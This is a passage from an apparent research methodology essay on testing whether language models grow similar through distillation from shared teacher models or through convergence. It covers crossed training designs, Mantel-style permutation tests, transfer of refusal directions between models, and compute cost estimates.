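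The fourth is a series of groups in which students could get 0, 1, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of their post-training answers from Kestrel and the rest from people, with the total held constant. Excess similarity should rise with Kestrel's share if Kestrel is the cause, and should not depend on that share if the similarity comes from convergence. The small shares are important because the effect may level off early. In on-policy distillation, a few hundred distinct text samples, each reused many times, produced about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 samples did.

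The last addition is a corpus from before chat assistants, which requires new pretraining. A crawl that ends before November 2022 contains almost no AI-written text, so any similarity between models trained on it is easier to attribute to human writing. A similar test exists for refusal in LLaMA 1, but it compared models from different companies. Here the researchers could train the same architecture on an old crawl and a recent one. The web has changed in other ways too, so they should also train on the recent crawl after removing the pages that AI-text detectors flag. The detectors make mistakes, but if removing those pages makes the models more like those trained on the old crawl, AI text is a likely cause of the difference.

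### Shuffling models instead of pairs

Each model appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so the scores are not independent. Suppose one training run goes wrong and the resulting model scores 0.10 lower with each of the others. That model appears in one pair in the first row of the table and in two pairs in each of the next three. Because the design is balanced, all four means fall by 0.025 and the differences between them stay the same. The significance test still has to allow for the shared models.

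Two of the ten largest PolyPythias models were outliers, so this experiment may also produce bad runs. Stopping them early would save little computation, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to reliably predict a model's final performance from statistics of its weights. The researchers should set a rule in advance for when to replace a run, based only on training loss.

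A test that shuffles whole models avoids the problem of dependent pairs:

1. Compute the average teacher effect, which is 0.09 in the invented example.
2. Shuffle the labels "Kestrel" and "Osprey" among the four models trained on each corpus, leave the similarity scores as they are, and compute the effect again.
3. Do this for every possible arrangement of the labels.
4. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which the effect is at least as large as the real one.

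This is a version of the Mantel test, published in 1967. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes the original, which compares two tables of distances between the same items, such as the genetic and geographical distances between animal populations, and repeatedly shuffles the items in one table. Here, the second table records whether two models have the same teacher. The shuffle works because it keeps each model's scores together. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) makes the same point for networks, where every relabelled version has the same dependence between rows and columns as the real data.

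Eight models are also too few for this test to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. There are six ways to assign two Kestrel and two Osprey labels to the four models trained on one corpus, so there are 36 ways for both corpora. Swapping the two names everywhere doesn't change which models share a teacher, which leaves 18 different arrangements. Even if the real arrangement gives the largest effect, the p-value is 1/18, or about 0.056.

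Excess similarity does better because it compares students with a particular teacher, so swapping the teachers' names can change the result. All 36 arrangements therefore count, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.028. A third training run for each combination would solve the problem for every measure. Using two copies of each base model, one for each teacher, could also reduce costs, but the researchers would have to leave out pairs made up of two copies of the same model because they share weights.

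| Design | Pretraining runs | Chat models | Smallest p, teacher effect | Smallest p, corpus effect | Smallest p, excess similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs per combination | 8 | 8 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| Two base models per corpus, each with both teachers | 4 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.063 |
| Three runs per combination | 12 | 12 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Three base models per corpus, each with both teachers | 6 | 12 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.016 |

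The design with six base models looks like the most efficient way to study the effects of teacher models. It can't establish an effect of the pretraining corpus, because it includes only six models with different pretraining.

Ecologists have used Mantel tests widely but now distrust some of those uses. *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association* (2023) notes that critics object to the tests' low statistical power and to their excess of false positives when nearby places resemble each other. The Molecular Ecologist's *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?* (2015) argues that the test is valid when the question is about differences between pairs, as it is here.

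The criticism matters more for comparisons of released models, because models released in the same month resemble each other for many reasons, much as neighbouring places do. The partial Mantel test is meant to remove the effect of a third variable, such as the gap between release dates, but similar objections apply to it.

Comparisons of released models also need a different test statistic, because two models from the same developer often share a tokenizer and are similar in size. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* cites earlier work in which this kind of correlation between predictors made tests based on raw regression coefficients unreliable. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error largely fixed the problem. In the crossed experiment, the groups are balanced, so teacher and corpus are uncorrelated.

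The researchers also have to choose which layers to compare. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared every layer of one model with every layer of another and found the highest similarity between layers at about the same relative depth, for every pair of models tested. The paper resampled whole blocks of the grid of scores instead of single cells because neighbouring layers are alike. The crossed experiment could compare layers at the same relative depth, chosen beforehand, to avoid the inflated scores that come from searching for the best match.

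### A separate test for safety directions

The models could score 0.90 overall and still refuse different requests, so harm and refusal need their own test. That test could adapt the method of Sadeghi and Becker, who moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between chat models.

First, the researchers fit a linear map between two models' activations using neutral text, such as encyclopedia sentences. They leave out harmful requests, because a map fitted on them could learn to line up the very distinction the test is about. They then calculate the first model's refusal direction in the usual way, use the map to move it into the second model, and add it to the second model's activations. If the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways, the second model should start refusing harmless requests. The measure is

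shared effect = (effect of the transferred direction) / (effect of the receiving model's own direction).

Suppose the second model normally refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests. It refuses 92 per cent with its own direction added and 47 per cent with the transferred direction added. Subtracting the 2 per cent baseline from both gives a shared effect of 45/90, or 0.5.

Pushing a model harder along a direction changes more than refusal, so the comparison is fair only if both directions disturb the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker measured disturbance as the average change in next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, and compared directions at the same level of disturbance. The random baseline direction should also be tested at that level.

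The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that changes behaviour most. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The two kinds of direction also need different maps between models. A steering direction is a change in activations, so it goes through the map from the first model to the second. A detector scores activations, so the second model's activations must be mapped back into the first model's space before the detector is applied. Testing both kinds of direction would show whether two models share only the ability to recognise harmful requests or also the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal.

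Each pair of models gives two results, one for each direction of transfer, so eight models give 56 results. Comparing the average results for the four kinds of pair gives the teacher effect, the corpus effect and the remainder for refusal alone. If post-training determines the details of refusal, as the comparisons of base and chat models suggest, the teacher effect should be larger for refusal than for overall similarity, and larger for borderline requests than for obvious ones.

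Sadeghi and Becker decided before their experiments to count a ratio of 0.8 or more as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak. The results for most of their 12 pairs were inconclusive, so a study of refusal would need many test prompts to tell a ratio of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

### Cheaper substitutes and their costs

Pretraining takes most of the compute. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* retrained several models with 160 million parameters on one machine with eight A100 chips, using about 300 billion tokens per run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 3 × 10²⁰ operations for such a run. At a third of the chips' peak speed, that would take about four days.

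Larger models need far more computation, so Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters. They mention that another group trained a Llama 2 7B model ten times with different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each time, but those checkpoints are not public. By the same rule, one of those runs needs about 30 times as much computation as a 160-million-parameter run. The table gives rough estimates on that basis. The 10 billion tokens for continued training are only an example.

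| Option | New pretraining | Days on one eight-chip machine |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, 160 million parameters | 300 billion tokens each | 32 |
| Six base models, 1 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens each | 50 |
| Eight models, 7 billion parameters | 210 billion tokens each | 980 |
| Continued training of an open 7B model, eight runs | 10 billion tokens each | 47 |
| Existing suites of base models | None | None |
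| Comparison of models by release date | None | None |

The last two options still need computation for post-training or for running the models, but much less than pretraining would take.

Among the existing suites, DataDecide fits the design best. Its one-billion-parameter models have three complete runs for each corpus, so two corpora would provide the six base models in the cheaper design. Researchers would only have to post-train each one twice. However, its corpora overlap, and models trained on different corpora can share starting weights, so it would be best to choose two corpora with little in common and leave out pairs with the same starting weights.

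*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also includes four Pythia models trained with the same version of the training code, two on the Pile and two on DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus. But one of the Pile models is the retrained original that behaved unusually, and it started from the same weights as one of the DCLM models.

All of these models may also be too small to have a refusal direction worth studying. The 160-million-parameter models could not follow instructions, so the researchers measured their preferences by having them complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the". Experiments on small models can show whether a teacher's traits change a student's activations, but a convincing study of refusal probably needs models with several billion parameters.

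Continued training reaches that size with less compute. The researchers take an open base model, train copies of it further on corpus A or B, and then post-train each copy on answers from Kestrel or Osprey. Every copy inherits the same weights and most of the same pretraining, so similarity will be high in all four groups, and a refusal direction from one copy may work in another without any map. The shared-initialisation theorem also applies if the teacher started from the same base model, which could exaggerate the teacher effect. This design is useful for comparing teachers within one family, but the similarity that teacher and corpus don't explain comes mostly from shared weights and is almost no evidence about convergence.

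Using base models from different developers would remove the shared weights, but it would bring back the uncertainty about what those developers trained on. Rawat and colleagues describe the ancestry of current models as already heavily entangled.

The third substitute uses release dates as a natural experiment. R1 came out between the preview and final versions of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and all three have public weights. Researchers could measure how much more the final version's activations resemble R1's than the preview's did, then subtract the change in resemblance to an equally capable model that QwQ is unlikely to have learned from. A positive difference would suggest that R1 affected QwQ's internals. The main cost would be running the models.

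As in reference-based detection, this comparison is weak because Alibaba could have changed other things between the two versions. With only one teacher and one student, the researchers also have no pairings to shuffle, so they can't calculate a p-value for the teacher effect. They would need many such cases, with teachers that appeared at different times. For closed teachers such as Claude, outsiders could compare only the models' answers.
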